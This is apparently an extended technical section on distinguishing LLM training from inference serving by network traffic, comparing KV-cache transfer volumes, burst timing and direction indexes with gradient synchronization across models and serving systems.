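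Newer designs shrink the cache further. Latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, and the model can recover the keys and values of all heads from it. *SAC* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this list has 512 numbers in DeepSeek-V3.2, plus 64 that encode the token's position. At two bytes per number, each token takes 1,152 bytes per layer, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 405B. A context of 128K tokens (131,072) takes 9.2 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3.2 and would take about 68 in the Llama model.

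A sliding-window attention layer looks back only a fixed distance, so it needs the cache for only the most recent tokens. *Performance Comparison Of Transport Mechanisms For LLM KVCache Transfers* counts the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. An ordinary layer needs enough blocks for the whole prompt, while a sliding-window layer needs enough for the prompt or the window, whichever is shorter. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a sliding-window layer would send 64 blocks whether the prompt had 2,000 tokens or 200,000.

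The paper checks its formula against profiles of three models on H100 GPUs. Gemma 4 31B, which uses sliding windows, sent much less data than the other two. Qwen 3 32B and a Mistral model with 128 billion weights sent the same amount per layer, so their totals differed only because they have different numbers of layers. Model size is therefore a poor guide to cache size.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Developers usually combine it with a smaller number of full-attention layers, and only those layers add to the cache as the prompt grows. In Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-weight model, seven of every eight layers use linear attention and the eighth uses latent attention. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that latent attention cuts the cache by a factor of about 4.5 and that mixing in the linear layers cuts it by another factor of 8, for a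 total of about 36.

With sparse attention, the model reads only the cache entries that seem most relevant to the current token, which reduces computation, but it has to keep all of them because a later token might need others. Prefill gets faster while the cache stays about the same size, so prefill produces cache data at a higher rate.

### Measured prefill speeds

*Prefill-as-a-Service* compares models by the rate at which one instance produces cache:

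cache output rate = cache size ÷ prefill time

The Moonshot AI and Tsinghua researchers timed the prefill of six models on eight H200 GPUs. The rates in the table come from those timings and the cache sizes. They are the speeds at which the network would have to carry the cache to keep up with prefill, not measurements of actual traffic.

| Model | Attention | 1K tokens, Gbit/s | 32K tokens, Gbit/s | 128K tokens, Gbit/s |
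|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Grouped-query | 4.9 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Grouped-query | 4.1 | 33.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Linear and grouped-query, 3:1 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Sliding-window and grouped-query, 5:1 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Kimi Linear | Linear and latent, 3:1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Linear and latent, 7:1 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

At 32K tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache 13 times as fast as MiMo-V2-Flash on the same hardware. Its rate is about 7.5 Gbit/s per GPU, nearly four times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. MiniMax-M2.5 is a mixture of experts that uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so it processes a prompt much faster. By contrast, Ring-2.5-1T's rate falls as prompts get longer, because its fixed-size summaries make up most of a short prompt's cache and longer prompts take more time to process.

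The requirement for a whole cluster follows by multiplication:

outgoing bandwidth = number of GPUs ÷ GPUs per instance × cache output rate

For 512 GPUs and prompts averaging 32K tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 needs 3.8 terabits per second, Qwen3-235B needs 2.1, and Ring-2.5-1T needs about 0.17. The choice of model alone changes the requirement by a factor of more than 20.

The paper's case study uses an internal Moonshot AI model that has a trillion weights and combines linear and latent attention. The model's cache takes 191 MiB for a prompt of 1K tokens and 2,316 MiB for one of 128K. Part of the cache has a fixed size, and the rest grows by about 17 kilobytes per token, one-thirtieth of the growth per token for Llama 3.1 405B.

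In the case study, a cluster of 32 H200 GPUs prefills only prompts with more than about 19,400 uncached tokens, roughly half of all requests, and sends their caches to a second cluster for decode. The average traffic between the clusters is about 13 Gbit/s, or 0.4 Gbit/s per prefill GPU. This figure was calculated with a model of the system, using measured prefill times and cache sizes. It excludes traffic from the shorter requests, whose caches stay on the second cluster's own network.

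Hadi Salim and colleagues conclude instead that a GPU always produces cache faster than any link can carry it. Their slides give a time of 80 to 120 microseconds per layer for Gemma 4 with a 30,000-token prompt. That looks far too short if it is meant to cover the whole computation. A model with 31 billion weights needs about 1.9 quadrillion operations for such a prompt, which would take one GPU more than four seconds at the speed assumed for Llama. The timings in *Prefill-as-a-Service* are better evidence for average rates, and transfers at those rates leave most of a fast network's capacity unused.

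### Why coding agents move more

The calculations so far assume that a prefill machine computes each token's cache once and sends it once. This assumption does not hold for coding agents with prefix caching. When the model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file, the agent software adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Prefill may then compute the cache for only this short addition but still have to send the cache for the whole history.

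Yoon and Yu used a trace of coding-agent sessions published in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The trace covers about eight months of work by 43 developers with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median call reused 119,000 tokens of history, added 875 and produced 214. Yoon and Yu counted only the calls that fit Llama 3.1 70B's 128K window, so their median context is shorter, at 66,700 tokens.

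The calls in the whole trace contained 54.9 billion input tokens, of which the services had to newly process only 2.3 billion. Sending the full cache at every call would therefore move about 23 times as much data as sending only the newly computed part.

The developers recorded their own daily use, so the trace may not be typical, but other sources report similar patterns. Yoon and Yu cite a median prompt of 68,000 tokens for GitHub Copilot. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code sent about 480,000 prompt tokens per request at one company, and that 99.3% of them came from the cache. Such percentages measure how much context the service reused, but not how much crossed a network, because a machine can also read a cache from its own memory.

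Sending only the new tokens' cache can greatly reduce traffic for Llama 3.1 405B. In a call with 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones, the full cache is 62 gigabytes. Computing the new tokens, including their attention to the history, takes about 3.9 seconds of one GPU's time at 400 trillion operations per second. If every call transferred the full cache, a busy prefill GPU would send about 126 Gbit/s on average, eight times the gradient rate of the 16,384-GPU training run. If the decode machine already held the history's cache, the rate would be about 0.9 Gbit/s.

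Yoon and Yu modeled the same situation for Llama 3.1 70B, with prefill times fitted to their measurements on four H100 GPUs. When a turn moves to a decode instance that lacks its history, the median demand is 28.6 gigabytes per second per GPU, or 229 Gbit/s. This is the rate needed to finish the transfer within that turn's prefill time, not an average over a day or over all turns.

How often the whole cache moves depends on the router. Yoon and Yu report that Mooncake and DeepSeek, which route by load, send the full cache at every turn. In their simulation, session affinity, which keeps a conversation on the same decode instance, leaves only 7.6% of turns without their history. They also report that in tests of llm-d with coding agents, about half of the cache on the decode side had come from prefill.

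In the Llama 3.1 405B example, if 7.6% of calls involved a full transfer, traffic would average about 10 Gbit/s per prefill GPU. If about one call in eight did, the average would match the gradient rate of the large training run.

Prefix caching can also add traffic before prefill. Many services keep old caches in a pool of memory spread over several machines, and a prefill machine may have to fetch a request's cached prefix from there. The same cache then crosses the network twice, first to prefill and then to decode. By contrast, *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes a scheduler that tracks existing caches so that only the new part has to cross the link between data centers.

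### Sending less of the cache

A decode machine may not need the whole cache it receives. Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 used only 21% of the cache entries for a 128K-token context while generating a 1,000-token answer. Existing systems still fetch the full cache over RDMA because the model selects entries layer by layer, and fetching only those entries would require thousands of small RDMA reads, which would be too slow. The system built by Ma and colleagues keeps the cache in shared CXL memory and reads only the selected entries.

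*SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) sends the cache selectively over an ordinary RDMA network and is designed for rented cloud machines with slow links. At 25 Gbit/s, transferring the cache for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as prefill, assuming three-quarters of the prompt was already in a prefix cache. SMARTGEN first sends the entries that were most often important in a test run. The decode machine requests others as it needs them, and the rest follow when the network is idle. This shortens the wait for the second token by up to a factor of 4.3 but hardly changes the total number of bytes sent, because the whole cache is meant to arrive eventually.

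Quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits, reduces the total. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache, and Luo and colleagues mention a scheme that uses only 2 bits, which would cut it to roughly an eighth of its 16-bit size. Yoon and Yu cite a finding that on networks faster than 50 to 110 Gbit/s, sending the raw data is quicker than compressing the cache just for the transfer. Operators with the fastest networks therefore have the least reason to compress the traffic that an inspector would count.

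### Where the ranges overlap

Volume alone does not distinguish the two workloads. In these examples, cache transfers range from 0.4 Gbit/s per prefill GPU in Moonshot AI's case study to 126 Gbit/s for a coding-agent service that always moves the whole context. Gradient synchronization for Llama 3.1 405B ranges from 1.9 to 24 Gbit/s, depending mainly on how much text each copy of the model processes per step. An inspector who treated any average above 10 Gbit/s as training would catch the run on 16,384 GPUs but miss the runs on 8,192 and 2,048. The inspector would also wrongly flag a coding-agent service that moved the full cache for half of its calls, which would average about 63 Gbit/s.

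A byte count is more useful if the operator declares which model it serves, how it stores the cache and how many tokens it processes, because the inspector can then use the formulas to calculate an expected volume. For ordinary prompts, traffic several times that volume would call for an explanation. For coding agents, the expected volume can vary by a factor of more than 100 depending on how often the full history is transferred, so the inspector would also need the router's records of which decode instance handled each call.

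## Timing: the shape of the bursts

Two links can carry the same average load but differ in when they send data. In the Llama 3.1 405B training run on 16,384 GPUs, gradients average 16 Gbit/s per GPU, or 4% of a 400 Gbit/s link. A network card could reach that average by sending continuously at 16 Gbit/s or at full speed for 4% of the time. An inspector who cannot distinguish training from cache transfers by volume might still distinguish them by timing.

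### How to describe a burst

- Burst length is the time a link spends above a chosen rate, such as half its capacity. The gap is the time from the end of one burst to the start of the next.
- The peak-to-average ratio is the highest rate divided by the average rate.
- Periodicity is how regularly bursts start. One way to measure it is to divide the standard deviation of the times between starts by their mean. The result is 0 for clockwork and 1 for bursts that start at random, independently of one another.
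- Synchrony is the share of machines whose bursts start within a short time of each other, for example ten milliseconds.

A high peak-to-average ratio alone does not distinguish inference traffic from training traffic. *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, 2026) describes a low average with a high peak as characteristic of bursty inference traffic, but training traffic can have the same pattern. In the example above, gradients sent at full link speed have a peak-to-average ratio of 25.

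### One cache transfer over time

If the decode instance pulls the cache after prefill, the transfer is a single block. Lin and colleagues calculate that a 48-gigabyte cache from a 100,000-token prompt fills a 400 Gbit/s link for 0.96 seconds. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 0.84 seconds for a 42-gigabyte cache. The network card paces the data in hardware, which according to Lin and colleagues leaves essentially no idle gaps within a transfer.

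Both figures are for sending the whole cache over one link. When eight GPUs share the prefill and each has its own 400 Gbit/s card, they send the cache in eight simultaneous bursts of about 0.13 seconds. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the speed Meta reported for training, the eight GPUs need about 38 seconds to prefill 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B. A server that handles such prompts back to back would send for 0.13 seconds out of every 38, so its peak traffic would be nearly 300 times its average.

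Sending the block layer by layer splits it into equal pieces. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each card sends 126 pieces of about 51 megabytes. Each piece takes roughly a millisecond to send, but computing the next one takes about 0.3 seconds. If the card's counter were read once a second, it would show a nearly constant 1.4 Gbit/s for 38 seconds. For the pulled transfer, it would show one reading of about 52 Gbit/s, with zeros before and after.

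The pieces can vary in size. In a model that mixes full attention with sliding windows, a long prompt produces runs of small pieces with a large one in between. With chunked prefill, if the software cuts the prompt into chunks of 2,048 tokens and sends each chunk's cache as it forms, the pieces shrink to about a megabyte and follow each other every few milliseconds. Later chunks take longer because they attend to more text, so the gaps between pieces grow toward the end of the prompt.

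### Many requests on one link

A link in a real service carries the caches of many users, who send their prompts independently. *SARA* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models the link between prefill and decode as an M/G/1 queue, in which transfers of varying length arrive at random and share a single link. The full model, which also covers prefill and decode, predicted delays with mean errors below 5%.

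Standard results for this kind of queue show how the bursts change with load:

utilization = transfers per second × average cache size ÷ link capacity

average burst length = average transfer time ÷ (1 − utilization)

average gap = average transfer time ÷ utilization

Here a burst is any period in which the link is continuously busy, even if it contains several transfers. The simulation by Lin and colleagues provides realistic inputs. Its caches average 1.6 gigabytes, and its four spine switches have 100 Gbit/s links, on which an average transfer takes 0.128 seconds. The table shows the formulas' results for three of the simulation's request rates, assuming that each spine switch carries a quarter of the transfers.

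| Requests per second | Utilization | Average burst | Average gap | Peak-to-average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.13 s | 4.0 s | 31 |
| 25 | 80% | 0.64 s | 0.16 s | 1.25 |
| 30 | 96% | 3.2 s | 0.13 s | 1.04 |

At one request per second, the spine link carries isolated transfers. At 30 requests per second, it runs at full speed for seconds at a time with short breaks, and an observer could no longer tell where one cache ends and the next begins.

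A link with plenty of spare capacity can also look steady if the observer averages over enough transfers. If an average of *n* transfers start in each sampling interval, the readings vary around their mean by about

relative variation = √((1 + *c*²) ÷ *n*)

where *c* is the standard deviation of the cache sizes divided by their mean. Unequal prompts raise *c* and slow the smoothing. For its case study, *Prefill-as-a-Service* assumes prompt lengths between 128 and 128K tokens with a mean of about 27,000, spread so unevenly that the standard deviation is about 0.9 times the mean. If the cache grows in proportion to the prompt, readings that each cover 100 transfers vary by about 13%, and readings that cover 10,000 vary by about 1.3%.

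Real requests arrive less regularly than the formula assumes. The Moonshot AI and Tsinghua researchers describe production arrivals as bursty and warn that this can congest a link whose average load is modest. Their design sends caches layer by layer to smooth the traffic, and adjusts the routing when the link fills up. On the decode side, arrivals can be nearly continuous. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), about serving the model GLM-5.2 on 24 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, reports that new requests reached the decode instance so steadily that they constantly triggered a slow path in the software.

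### How busy cache links are in practice

Published estimates of link use disagree. Hadi Salim and colleagues, in their study for the 2026 Netdev conference on Linux networking, expect a production link to run at full capacity most of the time. They checked their cache-size formula on three models and ran network tests without GPUs. For these tests, they connected two servers directly with a single 100 Gbit/s link, and a program waited for the calculated duration of each layer before sending the corresponding amount of data.

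In those tests, two versions of TCP that avoid extra copying filled the link. RDMA reached only 45 Gbit/s and slowed down further with long prompts, which the researchers traced partly to how this card looks up memory addresses. A burst carrying the same cache would therefore have lasted more than twice as long over RDMA as over TCP. The researchers describe the transfer as bulk and one-way, limited by throughput rather than by the delay of individual messages.

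The tests support the description of a single transfer better than the forecast of busy links. That forecast applies only to prefill GPUs that never pause, and it rests on the study's implausibly short computation times. *Prefill-as-a-Service* uses measured prefill times and reaches the opposite conclusion, calling the network inside a data center "far from being a bottleneck". In its measurements, MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache fastest, at 60 Gbit/s on eight GPUs. That rate would use 60% of the Netdev testbed's single link, but only 7.5% of the 800 Gbit/s available to each server in the case study's decode cluster.

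Production data from Alibaba suggest that transfers can take much longer than such calculations imply. In the application Yoon and Yu analyzed, the average transfer took 1.10 times as long as prefill in the median hour. The ratio of transfer time to prefill time in the Llama 3.1 405B example above is about 0.003.

Several things could explain the gap. Prefix caching shortens prefill, but the cache for the whole history may still have to be sent. Yoon and Yu estimate that when a coding agent's turn lands on a new decode instance, prefill takes a median of 176 milliseconds with Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s, and sending the cache over a 400 Gbit/s link takes about 64% as long. If each GPU gets only half that bandwidth, the transfer delays the first token by a median of 67 milliseconds. Transfers that share a link also slow each other down, and the recorded time may include waiting.

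The ratio of 1.10 compares two durations, and a transfer can take a long time at a low speed, so the ratio does not show that the links were full. If each server had prefilled one prompt after another without a pause and used its whole link for every transfer, it would have produced cache data faster than the link could carry it. Either the transfers ran below full speed or the servers had idle time between prompts. The ratio is good evidence that cache transfers are not always brief spikes, but it covers only one application.

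*RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) also reports that transfers take noticeable time. On a server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, four for each phase, the transfer added an average overhead of 1.9 times to the wait for the first token. The overhead was greatest for short prompts, because they leave less computation to overlap with the transfer. All three researchers work for AMD and propose a system that avoids the transfer, and their test moved caches only within the server.

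### The rhythm of training

Training alternates between computing and exchanging data, so its traffic comes in bursts. In 2024, Alibaba's paper on HPN, its training network, reported a small number of periodic bursts of up to 400 Gbit/s from each server, and Meta's paper on its RDMA training network reported flows that switch on and off within milliseconds.

More recent measurements show how repetitive the pattern is. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic of one GPU during the training of a 145-billion-weight model. Pipeline parallelism splits each batch into *m* micro-batches, and the GPU's traffic consisted of 2*m* nearly identical blocks per step, one for each micro-batch's forward pass and one for its backward pass. Each block contained several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline message, and the durations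 stayed the same throughout training. The researchers could calculate the pattern in advance from the model's dimensions and how the operator had divided it.

The same regularity appears across a cluster. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) examined a trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 A100 GPUs. Data flows competed for links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. *HyGra* (2026) likewise describes bandwidth and switch queues that cycle between bursts and steady phases.

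When Llama 3.1 405B is trained on 16,384 GPUs, each GPU sends 12.6 gigabytes of gradients once per 6.2-second step, which takes about 0.25 seconds at full link speed. All the GPUs that hold the same pipeline stage have to take part at nearly the same time. Different stages finish the backward pass at different times, so their bursts can be offset from one another, but the offsets are the same in every step.

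GPUs send pipeline activations between those bursts. If each micro-batch is one sequence of 8,192 tokens, a GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends a message of about 34 megabytes every 0.2 seconds on average, and each message takes 0.7 milliseconds. A cache sent layer by layer produces similar traffic, with a 51-megabyte piece every 0.3 seconds that takes one millisecond to send. Over a window of half a minute, the size and spacing of the pieces would hardly distinguish a long prefill from pipeline training. The gradient burst every six seconds would distinguish them. A longer window would too, because a training run continues unchanged for days, while the next prompt has a different length.

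Mixture-of-experts models make training traffic less uniform. The amount of data each GPU sends to each expert depends on the text, so burst sizes vary from batch to batch. But Li and colleagues found that each expert layer makes four exchanges per batch, and that the first determines the other three. Each of those either repeats the first or swaps its senders and receivers.

### What the sampling interval hides

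An inspector may not see any of this detail. A byte counter keeps a running total, so the difference between two readings gives only the average rate over the interval.

Suppose two network cards both average 16 Gbit/s. One is in the Llama 3.1 405B training run and sends only the gradient bursts. The other is in a prefill server for coding agents, where each card sends its share of a long conversation's cache at random moments, on average about 3.8 seconds apart. Each share averages 7.7 gigabytes, and the cache sizes vary as much as the prompts in Moonshot AI's case study. Both cards send at 400 Gbit/s whenever they send. The readings below are calculated.

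| Interval between readings | Training | Cache transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | Full speed for 0.25 s, then 6 s of silence, repeated | Full speed for 0.15 s on average, with irregular lengths and gaps |
| 1 second | About 100 Gbit/s every 6 s, sometimes split over two readings, otherwise zero | Zero in about three-quarters of readings, very uneven in the rest |
| 15 seconds | Mostly 13 or 20 Gbit/s, depending on whether two or three bursts fall in the interval | 16 Gbit/s, give or take 11 |
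| 5 minutes | 16.1 or 16.4 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s, give or take 2.5 |

One-second readings don't show how long a burst lasts, but they still show the period clearly. In 15-second readings, individual bursts disappear, and training traffic is recognizable only because it switches between two levels with unusual regularity. If each training step lasted exactly five seconds, that pattern would disappear too, because every reading would contain three bursts. In five-minute readings, the only remaining difference is that training traffic varies less. Changes in demand over the day would still be visible in a service with human users.

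Adding up traffic across servers smooths cache transfers but not training bursts. Cache transfers are independent, so across 64 such prefill servers the variation in five-minute readings falls from about 15% to 2%, close to that of training. Training bursts coincide, so adding servers from the same pipeline stage only makes the pulse larger. With one-second readings, the total for 64 training servers would still drop to zero between bursts, while the total for the 64 prefill servers would vary by about a third around its mean. Synchrony therefore remains useful to an inspector who sees only a group's total, provided the readings are frequent enough.

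*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports network traffic from training jobs on an 800-GPU cluster used for a Japanese medical language project. The network cards were read about once a minute. In the busiest minute of a job on 64 servers, each of the eight ports on one server averaged about 22.6 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, out of a possible 100. In another job, six ports reached 18.9 and the other two only about 8. Konishi and colleagues warn that one-minute readings smooth out bursts shorter than a second and may underestimate the peaks. An average of 23% could come from full-speed bursts about a quarter of the time or from a steady flow at about a quarter of full speed.

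### Cases that blur the difference

Serving traffic becomes periodic when the work is uniform. If an operator runs Llama 3.1 405B on eight GPUs and prefills 8,192-token prompts in batches of 16, each batch takes about 33 seconds, ignoring attention computation. Each GPU then sends 8.5 gigabytes in 0.17 seconds. A network counter on that server would record equal bursts at equal intervals, as it would for training with a 33-second step.

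Offline inference makes such regularity plausible. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents has no user arrivals to disturb the schedule. It can sort the documents by length, keep every server busy and start them all at the same time, but nothing in the work keeps the servers synchronized after that. If one runs 1% faster than another, the two are a full cycle apart after 100 batches, or just under an hour. In training, the gradient exchange resynchronizes every copy of the model at each step. An inspector who could compare the servers over several hours would see the difference, unless the operator's scheduler released each batch to all servers at once, which would leave the faster servers idle while the slower ones finished.

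Decode traffic is also periodic when a model's experts sit on different machines, because the experts exchange data for every new token. At 40 tokens per second, the target in Moonshot AI's case study, and one token per step, this pattern would repeat every 25 milliseconds on all the machines in the group. Periodic, synchronized traffic therefore does not prove that training is taking place, although these exchanges recur much faster than the training steps described above and each is far smaller than a gradient burst.

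Training traffic can also lose its sharp bursts. To save time, software often sends data while the GPUs are still computing. When Konishi and colleagues profiled a GPT-3 training benchmark, 72% of communication time overlapped with computation on 32 servers and 67% on 64. If the Llama 3.1 405B run spread its gradients evenly over two-thirds of each step, each card would send 24 Gbit/s for 4.1 seconds and then nothing for 2.1 seconds. The peak-to-average ratio would fall from 25 to 1.5, lower than that of a half-loaded link carrying cache transfers, but the 6.2-second period would remain. The period would disappear only if the software spread the gradients over the entire step, which would leave a constant 16 Gbit/s, much like the combined traffic of many independent prefill servers.

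## Direction: who sends to whom, and whether anything comes back

A training GPU that spreads its gradient traffic evenly over each step and a pool of busy prefill servers can both send a steady 16 Gbit/s. The training GPU also receives as much as it sends, while the prefill servers receive almost nothing.

### The direction index and the traffic matrix

The direction index puts this difference into one number for a machine, over a stated time window:

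direction index = (bytes sent − bytes received) ÷ (bytes sent + bytes received)

A machine that only sends has an index of +1, one that only receives has −1, and one that does both equally has 0.

A traffic matrix has a row for each sending machine and a column for each receiving machine, and each entry is the number of bytes sent from one to the other. The sum of a machine's row is the bytes it sent, and the sum of its column is the bytes it received. A plain byte counter records only these totals, so an inspector also needs the source and destination addresses of each transfer to fill in the entries.

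The table shows four small invented matrices for machines A, B, C and D. The amounts are in gigabytes, and the direction index is in brackets. In the first column, A and B run prefill while C and D run decode.

| Machine | Cache transfers | Gradient ring | Training pipeline, whole step | Inference pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to C, 4 to D (+1) | 10 to B (0) | 10 to B (0) | 10 to B (+1) |
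| B | 3 to C, 7 to D (+1) | 10 to C (0) | 10 to A, 10 to C (0) | 10 to C (0) |
| C | Sends nothing (−1) | 10 to D (0) | 10 to B, 10 to D (0) | 10 to D (0) |
| D | Sends nothing (−1) | 10 to A (0) | 10 to C (0) | Sends nothing (−1) |

Real cache transfers come close to the ideal values. For a 100,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, the prefill machine sends about 52 gigabytes. It receives only the prompt, which is 400 kilobytes at four bytes per token, and some short control messages. The prefill machine's index is therefore above +0.99, and the decode machine's is below −0.99.

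In ring gradient synchronization, each GPU sends as much data as it receives. In the Llama 3.1 405B run on 16,384 GPUs, that is 12.6 gigabytes each way per step. But each GPU sends to one neighbor and receives from the other, so each connection carries data in only one direction. An inspector who looked at one connection at a time could mistake the ring for cache transfers, because the balance appears only in each machine's total traffic.

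A training pipeline also carries equal traffic in both directions on each connection, because each stage sends back gradients as large as the activations it receives. The forward traffic resembles a cache transfer in direction and, summed over the whole pipeline, in bytes per token, but serving has no equivalent of the backward traffic.

### How stable the partners are

The traffic matrix for training repeats at every step, while the one for cache transfers depends on the router. The evidence on how often the destination changes is mixed. In Alibaba's production data, Yoon and Yu found that the least-used decode instance in a group changed between consecutive five-minute windows 42% of the time. A router that always picks the least-used instance would therefore often switch destinations. But one of the schedulers in their simulations, which prefers an optical circuit that is already in place,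 sent 92% of consecutive agent requests to the same decode instance as the previous request.

A long window also hides changes in which machines send to which. If a router spreads requests evenly across machines over a day, every prefill machine will have sent about the same amount to every decode machine, and the next day's traffic matrix will look much the same. The matrix will still differ in shape from a training matrix, because each prefill machine sends to many decode machines that send nothing back, while a GPU in a ring or pipeline has only a few neighbors.

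### Choosing the window and the level

Traffic measured over less than a full training step can make a pipeline look one-way. Suppose the Llama 3.1 405B run used a simple schedule, with one continuous run of layers per stage, 16 micro-batches per step and a backward pass that takes twice as long as the forward pass. The first stage would send all its activations in the first 1.1 seconds of the 6.2-second step, and the first gradient would return after about 3.1 seconds. The stage's pipeline traffic would have an index of +1 at the start of the step and −1 in the second half. Meta's interleaved schedule mixes the two directions more. A stage in the middle of the pipeline stays near 0 throughout the step, because it sends as much as it receives.

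The result depends as much on whether the inspector counts traffic by port, server or pool. Suppose each server uses four GPUs for prefill and four for decode, and sends its caches to other servers. The four prefill ports are near +1 and the four decode ports are near −1, but the server is near 0, like a server in a training run. A pool that contains only prefill servers is near +1. If a pool contains both phases, all the cache transfers are internal, and a counter at its edge registers only the text of prompts and answers.

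### Serving traffic that loses its direction

Some serving machines exchange a lot of data with each other in addition to the caches. When the experts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different servers, the traffic between them is nearly equal in both directions. If *c* is the rate at which a prefill machine sends cache and *e* the rate of the expert exchange in each direction, then

direction index = *c* ÷ (*c* + 2*e*)

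If a card sends 4 gigabytes of cache per second and exchanges 20 gigabytes per second each way with experts, it sends 24 gigabytes per second in total and receives 20, which gives an index of only 0.09.

These assumed rates are not extreme. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 48 layers. In each layer, the model sends every token to ten experts as a list of 2,560 numbers. If all ten experts were on other servers and each number took two bytes, a GPU would send and receive a total of up to 4.9 megabytes per token. That is more than nine times the size of one token's cache in Llama 3.1 405B, and this model's own cache is much smaller. Yao and He avoid this traffic between servers by keeping each copy of the experts inside one server. This is often not possible for larger models. In *Prorsa*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2026) spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3.2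 over 16 GPUs in two servers.

An inspector may be able to separate cache transfers from expert traffic. CloudMatrix384 puts them on different networks during decode. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at DeepSeek and universities, describes a system that keeps them on one network but in different lanes. Its InfiniBand switches and cards reserve about 99% of the bandwidth for a high-priority lane that carries the model's own communication. Cache transfers use a low-priority lane and whatever capacity is idle. If the network counts bytes separately for each lane, the index for the cache lane excludes expert traffic. But the operator decides what goes into each lane, so an inspector could not rely on the lane labels alone.

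### Stored prefixes and the reversed flow in DualPath

Prefix caching can turn the index of a prefill machine from +1 to 0 or even −1, depending on where the old cache is. Take the median call in the TraceLab trace of coding agents, which reused 119,000 tokens of history and added 875:

| Where the history's cache is | Prefill receives | Prefill sends | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prefill machine's own memory | Almost nothing | Cache of 119,875 tokens | +1 |
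| In a remote pool, and decode lacks it | Cache of 119,000 tokens | Cache of 119,875 tokens | 0.004 |
| In a remote pool, and decode already has it | Cache of 119,000 tokens | Cache of 875 tokens | −0.99 |

The calculation assumes that all the caches cross the same network card. Many clusters have a separate storage network, so only the transfer from prefill to decode crosses the card that connects the GPUs. In the cluster that Wu and colleagues used, each server has eight 400 Gbit/s cards for traffic between GPUs and one storage card for stored caches, datasets and checkpoints.

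DualPath removes this separation. In the paper's agent traces, the context averaged 32,700 tokens and each turn added only 429, so 98.7% of the cache already existed. Reading this stored cache made the prefill servers' storage network cards the bottleneck, while those on the decode servers were almost idle. To use both sets of cards, DualPath has the decode server read the stored cache for some requests and send it to the prefill server over the GPU network, layer by layer. The prefill server then computes the new tokens and sends back only their cache. For such a request, the prefill server's index is about −0.97.

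Other requests still take the usual route, in which the prefill server reads the old cache from storage and sends the complete cache to decode. The mix follows from the number of servers. If every storage card reads at full speed and the load is balanced, each server brings in the same amount of old cache and passes it to the other side. With *P* prefill servers and *D* decode servers, and leaving out the small contribution of new tokens, the formulas that Wu and colleagues give for each path lead to

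prefill index = (*P* − *D*) ÷ (*P* + *D*)

Their main test with DeepSeek-V3.2 had two prefill servers and four decode servers. The prefill index would then be −⅓ and the decode index +⅓, the reverse of the usual signs. With equal numbers of prefill and decode servers, both would be 0. These values leave out expert traffic, which would bring them closer to 0.

Wu and colleagues report that DualPath finished batches of agent work up to 1.87 times as fast as their existing system, which gives operators a reason to adopt it. DualPath also makes it more important where traffic is counted. It copies data between a server's own memory and its GPUs through the network card, so that the card can prioritize the model's communication. A counter on the GPU side of the card would include these copies, although they never reach a switch.

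vLLM's optional mode for long conversations, in which prefill reads earlier turns back from decode, weakens the direction in the same way. A long window is no remedy, because the return flow is part of normal operation.

### Servers that change roles

*Prefill-as-a-Service* points out that in a cluster with one type of accelerator, an operator can move any machine between prefill and decode as demand shifts. A machine that changes roles also switches between sending and receiving KV caches. Specialized chips can't change roles, so in a service that uses AMD GPUs for prefill and Cerebras chips for decode, the caches always go from the GPUs to the Cerebras chips.

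Systems vary widely in how fast they switch instances between prefill and decode. According to *Sangam* (2026), Mooncake rebalances its two pools on a daily cycle. *FluidPD* (2026) reports that SGLang has supported role switching since version 0.5.21, but an instance must first finish its current work. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which an instance can handle prefill and decode requests at the same time.

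If a server spends 14 hours a day on prefill and 10 on decode, and moves data equally fast in both roles, its index for the day is +0.17, though hourly readings would still be close to +1 or −1. The best choice for an inspector is therefore a window of several minutes, long enough to cover whole training steps and usually short enough to fall between role changes. For an instance that does prefill and decode at once, changing the window length does not reveal a direction.

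In an inference pipeline, activations go forward and nothing returns, so the first machine has an index near +1 and the last near −1, much like a prefill and a decode machine. A machine in the middle receives and sends equal amounts. Byte totals therefore cannot distinguish it from a training stage, but the matrix can, because only a training stage sends data back to the machine before it.

### Checkpoints and model loading

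Training also involves large one-way transfers, such as saving a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which a run can resume after a failure. A checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would be about 4.9 terabytes if it stored, in 32 bits each, every weight and the two extra numbers that a common training method keeps for it. Split evenly among 16,384 GPUs, that is only 0.3 gigabytes each. In a step that ended with a checkpoint, the index of a GPU's network card would rise from 0 to about 0.01.

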